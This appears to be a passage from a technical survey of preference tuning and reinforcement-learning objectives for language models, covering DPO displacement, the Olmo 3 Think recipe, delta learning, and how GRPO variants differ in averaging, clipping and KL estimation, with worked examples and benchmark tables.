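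A correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem can share most of their steps, so reasoning pairs may be especially prone to displacement. The best-known early evidence comes from Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They sampled 30 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K from Llama-2-70B-chat and formed 10 pairs per problem, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. They also added the human-written solution to the correct ones, in case the model had found none. After one round of training on the same pairs, the results were:

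| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Standard DPO | 61.8% |
| SFT on the chosen answers, then standard DPO | 60.3% |
| SFT on the human-written solutions | 63.5% |
| SFT on the model's correct solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO with an added likelihood term | 73.1% |

Under standard DPO, the chosen answers became less likely during training. With the extra term, they became more likely.

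Lanchantin and colleagues tried the same kind of term on mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and saw no benefit. They attribute this to the chosen answers' log-probabilities not falling much in their runs. They sampled new pairs throughout training, whereas Pang and colleagues trained for up to 5,000 steps on one set of pairs, which may explain the different results. The added term seems to help where displacement is a problem. A paper should therefore plot the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers separately, because a plot of only their difference would look healthy with or without displacement.

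The coefficient of the added log-likelihood term doesn't transfer easily to longer answers. Pang and colleagues used a coefficient of 1 and divided the log-likelihood by the length of the answer. For a 400-token answer, the term pushes up the chosen answer's log-probability with a gradient of 1/400 = 0.0025, compared with 0.05 from the DPO term at the start of training. For a 10,000-token chain of thought, the added term's gradient is only 0.0001. A team that copied the loss and its coefficient for a modern reasoning model would get a much weaker safeguard.

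### The preference stage of Olmo 3 Think

Developers of reasoning models have often skipped preference tuning, which many saw mainly as a way to match human tastes. The Allen Institute for AI used DPO between SFT and RLVR to improve reasoning in Olmo 3 Think, an openly documented model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built 200,000 preference pairs. For each prompt, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one, both with a chain of thought. No judge compared them, so in some pairs the rejected answer may be the better one. The team filtered the chosen answers by topic and removed those that named another developer's model. It left the rejected answers unfiltered because their mistakes might provide a useful contrast.

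The 32B model trained on all 200,000 pairs and the 7B model on 150,000. The loss averaged log-ratios per token, with β = 5. At a batch size of 128, one pass through the 7B model's pairs takes about 1,170 updates.

The team also compared DPO on the pairs with more SFT on the chosen answers, starting from a development checkpoint of the 7B model, to test whether imitating those answers was enough.

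| Training | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2024 | IFEval (instruction following) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 70.3 | 71.0 | 79.7 |
| More SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 | 61.0 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 75.7 | 75.2 |

The model got worse when trained to imitate Qwen3 32B, a stronger model that averages 83.2 on these benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that Qwen3's answers were weaker than the data the model had already seen in SFT, which included reasoning traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The settings of the extra SFT could also have contributed. The same answers were useful in DPO when each was paired with a much worse one.

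The released 7B model has scores for each stage, all averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| GPQA | 45.8 | 48.6 | 46.2 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

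DPO accounts for nearly all of the gain in programming, but it lowered the MATH and IFEval scores by 2 points each. Reinforcement learning more than reversed both losses but lowered the AIME 2024 score by 3 points. If a paper reported only the final model's results, readers would see AIME 2024 up by 2.0 and MATH up by 0.7, but not that the two scores moved in opposite directions at each stage.

The team also ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning from both the SFT model and the DPO model. The resulting models averaged 71.9 and 74.1 respectively over ten benchmarks, compared with 72.7 for DPO alone. These scores come from a single run, so the 2.2-point advantage of starting from the DPO model could partly be due to chance. The DPO model also solved more AIME problems than the SFT model within 32 attempts, which suggests that DPO did more than make the model more reliable on problems it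 could already solve.

A better score after DPO doesn't guarantee a better model after reinforcement learning. For Olmo 3 Instruct, a related model that answers without a chain of thought, the team limited the length difference between chosen and rejected answers in the chat data to 100 tokens. This lowered some scores after DPO, especially in mathematics. But the 7B model did better after reinforcement learning, possibly because shorter answers made better use of the 8,000-token limit.

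### Contrast and quality

The Olmo 3 recipe relies on delta learning, the hypothesis that a model can improve by learning from the difference between two answers, even if neither is better than what it could write itself. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, first tested this on a trivial skill, writing bold section headings. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer.

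| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

The reversed and equal pairs are important controls because they show that the effect does not come from DPO training in general. The result also shows that DPO can go far beyond the preference in its training pairs, since the pairs favoured one additional heading and the trained model made nearly every word a heading.

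The effect was much smaller for general ability. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. DPO with the model's own answers as chosen and a 3B model's answers as rejected raised this to 64.3, and reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2. Training on weak pairs from other models worked better. Tülu 3 8B SFT went from 57.2 to 63.4 on eleven benchmarks when Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B the rejected ones. The original Tülu 3 pairs, which used models of up to 72B and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judgments, gave 63.0.

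Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. They measure the skill of each model by α, the cosine of the angle between its weights and those of a perfect classifier. A student with skill α₀ learns to prefer the labels of a teacher with skill α_c to those of a weaker teacher with skill α_r. The useful part of its training signal is

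$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)$$

Only the gap between the teachers matters here, and both can be weaker than the student. But the signal shrinks as the student improves. With a gap of 0.1, the signal falls from 0.075 for a student at 0.5 to 0.010 for one at 0.95. The teachers' errors can also outweigh the signal if they resemble the student's errors, though this is unlikely when the classifier has many dimensions.

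To separate the effect of the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers from the effect of the chosen answers' quality, the team trained Tülu 3 8B SFT on each of the 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, always using the larger model's answer as the chosen one. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. The gains increased with the gap in ratings until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers helped little once the model that wrote them was about as good as the one being trained.

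Two results limit the claim that contrast matters more than quality. Chosen answers from the 1.5B model, which is much weaker than Tülu 3 8B SFT, helped less than their gap from the rejected answers predicted. Training on pairs that preferred the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model made the trained model worse than before DPO. In those runs, the likelihoods of chosen and rejected answers both fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid good answers, since even the rejected ones were better than its own. The two answers in each pair may also have been very similar, the condition Razin and colleagues linked to displacement.

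Olmo 3 reports the same problem from updating an older set of pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct. Using newer models to write the answers and a newer GPT judge gave an average score of 55.4, compared with 55.5 for the old pairs. Ensuring that weak models contributed answers raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst answer raised it to 57.4. Pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B alone gave 57.6, and combining both kinds of pairs gave 60.4.

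The evidence from reasoning models is thinner. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) compared DPO pairs from small models with pairs from a 235-billion-parameter model, using them to train models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. The pairs from small models worked slightly better on a measure of whether the trained model declines to answer when it should. The Olmo 3 Think experiment showed that a model could learn from pairs through DPO when SFT on the chosen answers failed. It did not vary the quality of the chosen answers, so it did not show that a weaker model could have written them.

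The contrast between chosen and rejected answers therefore seems to matter more than their quality, as long as the chosen answers are not far below the level of the model being trained and the rejected ones are not above it. Both conditions depend on the starting model, so a set of pairs that worked for one model may harm another. A paper should report the scores of both generators and the starting policy on the same benchmarks, as the Olmo 3 paper does.

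### Fixed pairs and fresh pairs

The original form of DPO is offline, so the preference pairs stay the same throughout training. As the policy changes, the pairs may no longer contain the kinds of mistakes it makes. Iterative, semi-online and online versions replace the pairs with new ones made from the current policy's answers, at intervals ranging from a whole pass through the data to a single update.

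Pang and colleagues found that generating new pairs with the updated model helped more than adding pairs to the first round. Doubling the number of first-round pairs raised GSM8K accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, whereas a second round with new pairs raised it to 78.0%. Two further rounds brought it to 81.6%. The team raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 after the second round to keep getting enough wrong answers, so a paper that uses this method must report its temperature schedule.

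Lanchantin and colleagues varied only the number of updates between refreshes and added GRPO for comparison. They trained separate models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for mathematics and for instruction following. GPT-4o judged the answers in the last two columns.

| Method | Updates between refreshes | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 47.4 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
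| Offline DPO | No refresh | 53.7 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO was clearly worse, even though the responses in its preference pairs came from the policy's own starting checkpoint. In mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates was enough to match GRPO, and the differences among the methods with refreshes are too small to rank them. The same interval was too unstable for instruction following, where a full pass through the data took only 32 updates. On Arena-Hard, GRPO beat online DPO with GPT-4o as the judge but lost 59.1 to 62.8 with an older GPT-4 model as the judge.

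Online DPO can also either refresh the reference model or leave it fixed. In the mathematics runs, leaving it fixed made answer length collapse and lowered rewards on validation problems. "Online DPO with β = 0.1" could describe either setup, so a paper has to give the refresh schedule for the reference model as well as for the pairs.

Zhang and Stratos (2026), in *ReNCE*, object that it is hard to draw strong conclusions from that study because both methods scored below 60 on MATH-500. They compared semi-online DPO with GRPO and DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, on the stronger Qwen3-4B. The average score over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.4 before training to 57.8 with DPO, 60.3 with GRPO and 61.8 with DAPO. They conclude that GRPO and DAPO significantly outperform DPO.

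The scores on individual benchmarks support this conclusion less clearly. DPO beat GRPO on four of the six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 4.2 points. GRPO's average is higher only because of its leads on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which have just 30 problems each, and mostly because of its 16.6-point lead on AIME 2025. The amount of training also differed. GRPO ran for 200 rounds of sampling with 4 updates each, and DPO ran for 80 rounds with 16 updates each. The comparison suggests that DPO may fall behind on the hardest problems, but the evidence isn't conclusive.

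Drawing preference pairs from a mixture of sources can work better than drawing them only from the current policy. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), a Gemma 7B model trained with three rounds of DPO reached 51.2% on MATH with answers from a mixture of sources and 49.5% with answers from the current policy alone. Sampling 6 answers per problem instead of 30 lowered the mixture result to 49.2%, probably because fewer of the hard problems had a correct answer to put in a pair.

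The rule for choosing a pair from many samples seems to matter less. Lanchantin and colleagues paired a random correct answer with a random wrong one, and using every possible pair of correct and wrong answers instead hardly changed the results. But a problem whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong gives no pair, so they had to skip roughly half of the mathematics problems in each batch. A paper should therefore report the number of training pairs as well as the number of prompts.

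### What to state

The settings for the 7B version of Olmo 3 Think show how little space a nearly complete description takes.

| Item | Olmo 3 Think 7B |
|---|---|
| Generators | Qwen3 32B for chosen answers, Qwen3 0.6B for rejected ones, both with chains of thought |
| Pair rule | The larger model's answer is the chosen one; filters apply only to chosen answers |
| Pair count | 150,000 |
| β | 5 |
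| Reference model | The policy at the start of the stage, kept fixed |
| Length treatment | Each log-ratio divided by the length of its answer |
| Masking | Maximum length of 16K tokens; no masking rule in the list of settings |
| Epochs and schedule | One epoch, batch size 128, learning rate of 8×10⁻⁸ with warm-up and linear decay |
| Stopping point | Set by the number of pairs, which the team chose by comparing benchmark scores and trying out the models |

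Masking means leaving certain tokens out of the loss. Masking the prompt makes no difference in standard DPO, because the prompt's log-ratio is the same for both answers and cancels, but it does matter with per-token averaging. In the earlier example, including a 300-token prompt would raise the lengths from 400 and 100 to 700 and 400. Even if the prompt's likelihood stayed the same, the difference per token would shrink from 0.2375 to 0.055, which has the same effect on the loss as dividing β by more than four. For agents, the paper must also state whether text returned by tools is included in the loss, since it differs between the two answers and doesn't cancel.

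A paper that uses DPO on long chains of thought should state how it handles answers over the token limit and what share of pairs this affects. The 32B version of Olmo 3 Think used a limit of 8K tokens in DPO, although the model can generate up to 32K. If the code truncates longer answers, the policy may be trained on two unfinished chains of thought, without the conclusions that made one better. If it drops them, the data may lose the hardest problems.

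The stopping point also depends on the learning-rate schedule. With linear decay, a run on 150,000 pairs ends at a learning rate near zero, but a run on 200,000 pairs still has a quarter of its decay left at that point, so stopping the longer run early would not reproduce the shorter one. The choice of stopping point can matter a good deal. In experiments for Olmo 3 Instruct, scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles began to fall after around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while AIME 2024 scores were still improving.

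## Specifying the policy-gradient objective

The objective of a reinforcement learning run determines how much the probability of each token in a rollout rises or falls. Many published objectives are called GRPO but differ in how they scale advantages, average over tokens, limit updates and penalise drift. For the same answers and rewards, one version penalises a token in a short wrong answer 14 times as much as a token in a long one, while another penalises both equally.

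### The PPO and GRPO objectives

Sampling is slow, so training software usually draws a large batch of rollouts and makes several updates with it. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. PPO measures the change with a probability ratio for each token:

$$w_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here y_t is the token at position t, y_{<t} is the part of the answer before it, and π_old is the policy that sampled the answer. If updates have raised a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.13, its ratio is 1.3. PPO maximises the average, over prompts and sampled answers, of

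$$\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\min\big(w_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where |y| is the length of the answer in tokens and A_t is the advantage of the token. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer limit.

Clipping stops a token from contributing to the update once its probability ratio has moved more than ε in the intended direction, but not when the ratio has moved the opposite way. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token has a positive advantage A. At a ratio of 1.3, the clipped term, 1.2A, is smaller than the unclipped 1.3A, so the minimum is a constant and the token stops contributing. At a ratio of 0.7, the minimum is the unclipped 0.7A, so training can still raise the token's probability. For a negative advantage, the token stops contributing below 0.8 but still contributes above 1.2.

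On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. TRL makes one update per batch by default. Hugging Face notes that this reduces the clipped objective to the unclipped one. A reported ε is therefore meaningful only if the paper also gives the number of updates per batch. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used 16 answers to each of 512 prompts and a mini-batch size of 512. The paper also reports that each batch gives 16 updates. Without that figure, readers could not tell whether the mini-batch size counted answers, as it does, or prompts, which would give one update per batch.

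PPO gets its advantages from a value network, which predicts the final reward from the prompt and the answer so far. If V_t is the prediction before token t and r_t is the reward at that token, then

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t,\qquad A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

With γ = λ = 1 and a single reward at the end, the advantage is that reward minus V_t. With λ = 0.95 and γ still 1, a temporal-difference error 100 tokens later is weighted by only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. The final reward then has almost no direct effect on the advantages of early tokens in a long chain of thought, which probably explains why λ mattered so much when DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO.

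GRPO has no value network. It samples G answers to the same prompt and gives every token of answer i the same advantage:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

It then maximises the average over prompts of

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big[\min\big(w_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big]$$

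where D_{i,t} estimates the divergence from the reference model at that token.

Two unspecified details of the advantage are minor. The formula doesn't show whether the standard deviation divides by G or by G − 1. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the right answer's advantage is 1.73 with G and 1.50 with G − 1. Some methods also subtract the mean reward of the other answers instead of the whole group's mean, which changes the centred rewards from 0.75 and −0.25 to 1 and −0.33. Both choices multiply every advantage by the same factor in groups of the same size, so they mainly affect the balance between the reward and the KL penalty.

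### One batch under three averaging rules

The factor 1/|y_i| in GRPO has larger consequences. Take four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 and lengths of 100, 100, 400 and 1,400 tokens. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the advantages are 1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Three common rules turn these into a weight for each token:

- Per-answer averaging, as in GRPO, divides the advantage by the answer's length and by the number of answers.
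- Averaging over all tokens divides it by the total of 2,000 tokens.
- A constant divisor without standard-deviation scaling divides the centred rewards, 0.75 and −0.25, by the number of answers and a fixed length, here a token limit of 2,000.

The table gives the weights multiplied by 10,000.

| Answer | Per-answer averaging | All tokens | Constant divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | 43.3 | 8.7 | 0.94 |
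| Wrong, 100 tokens | −14.4 | −2.9 | −0.31 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −3.6 | −2.9 | −0.31 |
| Wrong, 1,400 tokens | −1.0 | −2.9 | −0.31 |

The ratios within a column matter more than the overall size of the values, because the usual optimisers largely compensate for a uniform change in gradient scale. Per-answer averaging reduces the penalty on each token of a wrong answer as the answer gets longer, so a token in the 1,400-token wrong answer gets one fourteenth of the penalty of a token in the 100-token wrong answer.

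The other two rules penalise every token in a wrong answer equally, so longer answers have more influence on the update. Averaging over all tokens gives the longest wrong answer a total weight of −0.40 and the right answer only 0.09. No rule can weight all answers equally and all tokens equally unless the answers have the same length.

Averaging over all tokens and using a constant divisor give tokens the same relative weights within this batch, but not across batches. If the next batch has four times as many tokens, averaging cuts each token's weight to a quarter, while a constant divisor leaves it unchanged. A paper that uses a constant must also state its value. TRL's version uses the maximum answer length, so raising that limit shrinks the gradient even if every answer stays the same.

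"All tokens" is ambiguous too. Suppose the batch contains a second prompt whose four answers total 8,000 tokens. The objective printed in *DAPO* divides by the number of tokens in each prompt's group, so a token from the first group gets four times the weight of one from the second. TRL's version divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch, 10,000, and weights them all equally. According to *Loss Types* in the documentation for swift, another training library, a variant called BNPO divides by the number of tokens on each process, so its result depends on how the software distributes answers among GPUs.

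### Dr. GRPO and the evidence on length

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed the constant divisor in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They argue that GRPO's division by length biases it towards short answers among the right ones and long answers among the wrong ones, and that its division by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves. Their method, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions.

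Without the second division, a prompt with pass rate p has weight p(1−p) instead of √(p(1−p)). A prompt that the policy solves once in 16 attempts then has 23% of the weight of one it solves half the time, compared with 48% when the division is included. Removing the division makes the gradient match that of the expected reward, but it also reduces the influence of the hardest solvable prompts, which a developer may not want.

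To test the method, they trained the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on MATH problems with GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Under both methods, answers grew longer while the reward was rising. When the reward began to rise more slowly, answers kept growing under GRPO but stopped growing under Dr. GRPO. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was similar. DeepSeek had presented the growing length of R1-Zero's answers as a sign of emerging reasoning, but this experiment suggests that part of such growth can come from the loss. Because the experiment changed both divisions at once, it can't show how much each contributed. In a larger run, a 7B model trained with Dr. GRPO reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, but that result also depended on the choice of model, template and problems.

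The bias also affected PPO. The PPO formula sums over tokens, but in March 2025 Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the PPO code in all five repositories they examined, including TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, divided by answer length. Some papers, such as *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), write this division into the PPO formula. An implementation based on a formula may therefore compute a different loss from one based on existing code.

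Other experiments support the mechanism but differ on how much it matters. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on right answers alone, as the length bias predicts. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on right and wrong answers and found the same trends with the corrected loss as with ordinary GRPO. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), per-answer averaging was unstable for Qwen3-1.7B-Base but stable for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The base model's answers to the same prompt varied much more in length, which makes the token weights more uneven.

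*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of averaging rules, because it tested common techniques one at a time in the same software. Averaging over all tokens worked better for Qwen3-8B-Base, especially on hard problems, while per-answer averaging worked better on most datasets for the post-trained Qwen3-8B. Results for a new averaging rule on one kind of model may therefore not hold for the other.

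### DAPO's path from 30 to 50

Yu and colleagues began with plain GRPO on the Qwen2.5-32B base model and got 30 points on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reported 47 for its own reinforcement learning on the same model. Yu's group suspected that the R1 paper had left out important details, and published their code, 17,000 training problems and a table of successive improvements.

| Version | AIME 2024 | Change |
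|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | – |
| Leave truncated answers out of the loss | 36 | +6 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 | +2 |
| Add a penalty for very long answers | 41 | +3 |
| Average over all tokens | 42 | +1 |
| Add dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 | +8 |

Dynamic sampling discards prompts whose answers are all correct or all incorrect and draws new prompts until the batch is full. In plain GRPO, such prompts stay in the batch but don't contribute to the update.

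The table is good evidence that the full set of techniques worked, but weaker evidence for each technique. Each score averages 32 attempts per problem, which reduces sampling noise but not the variation between training runs. Yu and colleagues mention no repeated runs, so differences of one to three points could come from the training seed. The order in which techniques were added also affects their measured gains, because a later technique can only fix what earlier ones left. Dynamic sampling also draws more rollouts per update. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns about this extra sampling, though in Yu and colleagues' runs the model converged sooner because it needed fewer updates. They kept averaging the loss over all tokens, despite the small gain, because it made training more stable and the growth in length healthier.

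The effect of DAPO's length penalty depends on the rewards for right and wrong answers. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens and falls linearly to −1 at 20,480. DAPO gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a right answer of 18,432 tokens gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Without the penalty, GRPO's scaling would make rewards of 1 and −1 equivalent to rewards of 1 and 0. But the same penalty is twice as large relative to the gap between 1 and 0, so a team that copied it while using the more common 0-or-1 reward would discourage long answers more strongly.

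DAPO has no KL term. Yu and colleagues argue that a reasoning model has to move far from its initial policy anyway, so there is little reason to penalize it for doing so.

Descriptions of DAPO vary even though its code is open. The paper's summary lists four techniques, but its table has five steps, because the summary groups leaving out truncated answers and penalising long ones as one technique. Hugging Face lists five components in its instructions for reproducing DAPO in TRL and marks dynamic sampling, the step with the largest gain, as unsupported. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names averaging over all tokens as a key part of DAPO but gives an objective that averages per answer. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) still builds on DAPO, so these differences can pass into new methods and their baselines.

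### Clipping tokens or whole answers

DAPO raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, a change called clip-higher, to keep the policy's answers varied. A rare token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128 in one batch instead of 0.012. Yu and colleagues kept the lower limit at 0.8 because reducing it would let training push rare tokens towards zero.

*Tricks or Traps?* found that the benefit of clip-higher depended on the model. It hardly changed the variety of the Qwen3 base models' outputs and lowered their accuracy, but it consistently helped the post-trained versions. Among the upper limits tested, from 1.20 to 1.32, the 4B model did best at 1.32 and the 8B model at 1.28. With the upper limit set at 1.20, clipping mostly affected words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which often begin a new line of reasoning. At 1.28, it mostly affected common words such as "is"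 and "the". DAPO's two-point gain came from a base model, so the two papers' results conflict, although their models differ in size and generation.

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), from Alibaba's Qwen team, clips whole answers instead of tokens. It replaces the ratio for each token with one ratio for the answer:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

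This ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios. The reward applies to the whole answer, and Zheng and colleagues argue that the correction should too. They say a ratio based on one sampled token can't correct for the difference between two distributions and only adds noise, which builds up over long answers.

The change of definition also changes the meaning of ε. Zheng and colleagues used limits of 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it for GSPO, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has a positive advantage, and an update doubles the probability of one token and leaves the rest unchanged. GRPO clips that token and keeps the other 999. In GSPO the ratio becomes 2^(1/1000) ≈ 1.0007, which is above the limit of 1.0004, so the whole answer drops out of the update. GSPO with GRPO's ε of 0.2 would almost never clip.

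Zheng and colleagues compared GRPO and GSPO on a model built from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. After one update, about 10% of the experts active for the same answer had changed, which made the token ratios jump. GRPO converged only with a workaround that recorded the original experts and reused them. GSPO converged without this workaround and reached higher scores with the same amount of compute, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO.

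Weighting the update by the sequence ratio may contribute little. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with GSPO's clipping rule, once with this weight and once without it, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. This is expected, because the clipping limits keep the ratio within a few hundredths of a percent of 1, so multiplying the advantage by it barely changes the update. GSPO probably outperforms GRPO because of which answers it leaves out.

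GSPO also keeps per-answer averaging. Its gradient contains the factor 1/|y_i|, so each token in the longest wrong answer of the earlier batch still gets about a fourteenth of the penalty of each token in the shortest. Switching from DAPO to GSPO therefore changes both the averaging and the clipping, so a comparison between them doesn't isolate the effect of either change.

GSPO remains in use. *ACLArena* (2026) trains agents with it at every stage, and *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) chose it for stability with mixture-of-experts models. *HISPO* (2026) criticizes GSPO for treating a whole chain of thought as one unit, and applies corrections to segments instead. Other rules, such as SAPO, which swift supports, avoid a hard limit. SAPO gradually reduces a token's influence as its ratio moves away from 1, at a rate set by a temperature. For any of these methods, a paper that reports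 "clipping of 0.2" must also define the ratio.

### The KL term and its gradient

The KL penalty involves an average over every possible answer, so software estimates it from the sampled tokens. Let q be the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's. The two common estimators are

$$K_1=-\log q,\qquad K_3=q-1-\log q$$

In the earlier example, the prompt has two possible answers, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. The policy gives the right answer 80% of the time, so its true divergence from the reference model is 0.19 nats.

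| | Right answer (80%) | Wrong answer (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0.19 |
| K3 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.19 |

Both estimators are unbiased, meaning they give the true divergence on average. K3 varies less and is never negative, so many developers prefer it.

Training uses the gradient of the penalty, though, and an unbiased value doesn't guarantee an unbiased gradient. A change in the weights affects the average in two ways. It changes the estimate for each answer, and it changes how often the policy produces that answer. The full gradient therefore has two parts:

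$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[K]=\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta K]+\mathbb{E}\big[K\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

If the code puts the estimate in the loss, automatic differentiation gives only the first part, because it can't differentiate through the sampling. Subtracting the estimate from the reward instead gives only the second part.

In the example, we can take the gradient with respect to the log-odds of the right answer. A positive value means the penalty pulls the policy back towards 50%. The last column shows how language models behaved in *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025).

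| Estimator and placement | Average gradient in the example | Training in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Exact KL divergence | 0.22 | – |
| K1 in the reward | 0.22 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.08 | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | 0.30 | Stable |

When an estimator is used in only one place, only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient. With K1 in the loss, the gradient averages to zero, so it adds noise without constraining the policy. K3 in the reward gives a gradient with the wrong sign here. The penalty is 0.10 for the right answer and 0.58 for the wrong one, so the policy can lower it by becoming even more one-sided. K3 in the loss, the form that GRPO popularized, gives a gradient with the correct sign but for a different quantity, the divergence from the reference model to the policy at each token. Using either estimator in both places restores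 the correct gradient. In the K3 rows, for example, −0.08 + 0.30 = 0.22.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with values of β from 0.05 to 1. K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every value. K1 in the loss was unstable at several. At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss on average for both models, with these relative gains:

| Model | Mathematics | College physics, chemistry and biology |
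|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

Shah and colleagues recommend K1 in the reward as the default. Some of K3's disadvantage could come from a stronger penalty, because the same β does not necessarily penalize the policy equally in both forms, and a larger β generally lowered scores. They also measured the policies' variety and drift and found that neither directly explained the difference.

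Whether a KL penalty helps depends on the setting. In one experiment on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training worked best without one. When rollouts came from a policy many updates old, adding either the K1 estimator to the reward or the K3 estimator to the loss stabilised otherwise unstable training.

In GRPO, the placement of the penalty also affects its strength. If the code subtracts the penalty from the reward before dividing by the group's standard deviation, it divides the penalty too. The effective β is then roughly twice the stated value for a prompt that the policy solves half the time, and about four times for one it solves once in 16 attempts.

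### Several losses under one name

The table sets out the methods as their papers or official recipes define them. Lite PPO is the recipe proposed in *Tricks or Traps?*

| Method | Advantage divided by | Ratio | Averaging | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Group standard deviation | Token | Per answer | K3 in the loss |
| Dr. GRPO | Nothing | Token | Constant divisor | None |
| DAPO | Group standard deviation | Token | All tokens | None |
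| GSPO | Group standard deviation | Whole answer | Per answer | None |
| Lite PPO | Batch standard deviation | Token | All tokens | None |

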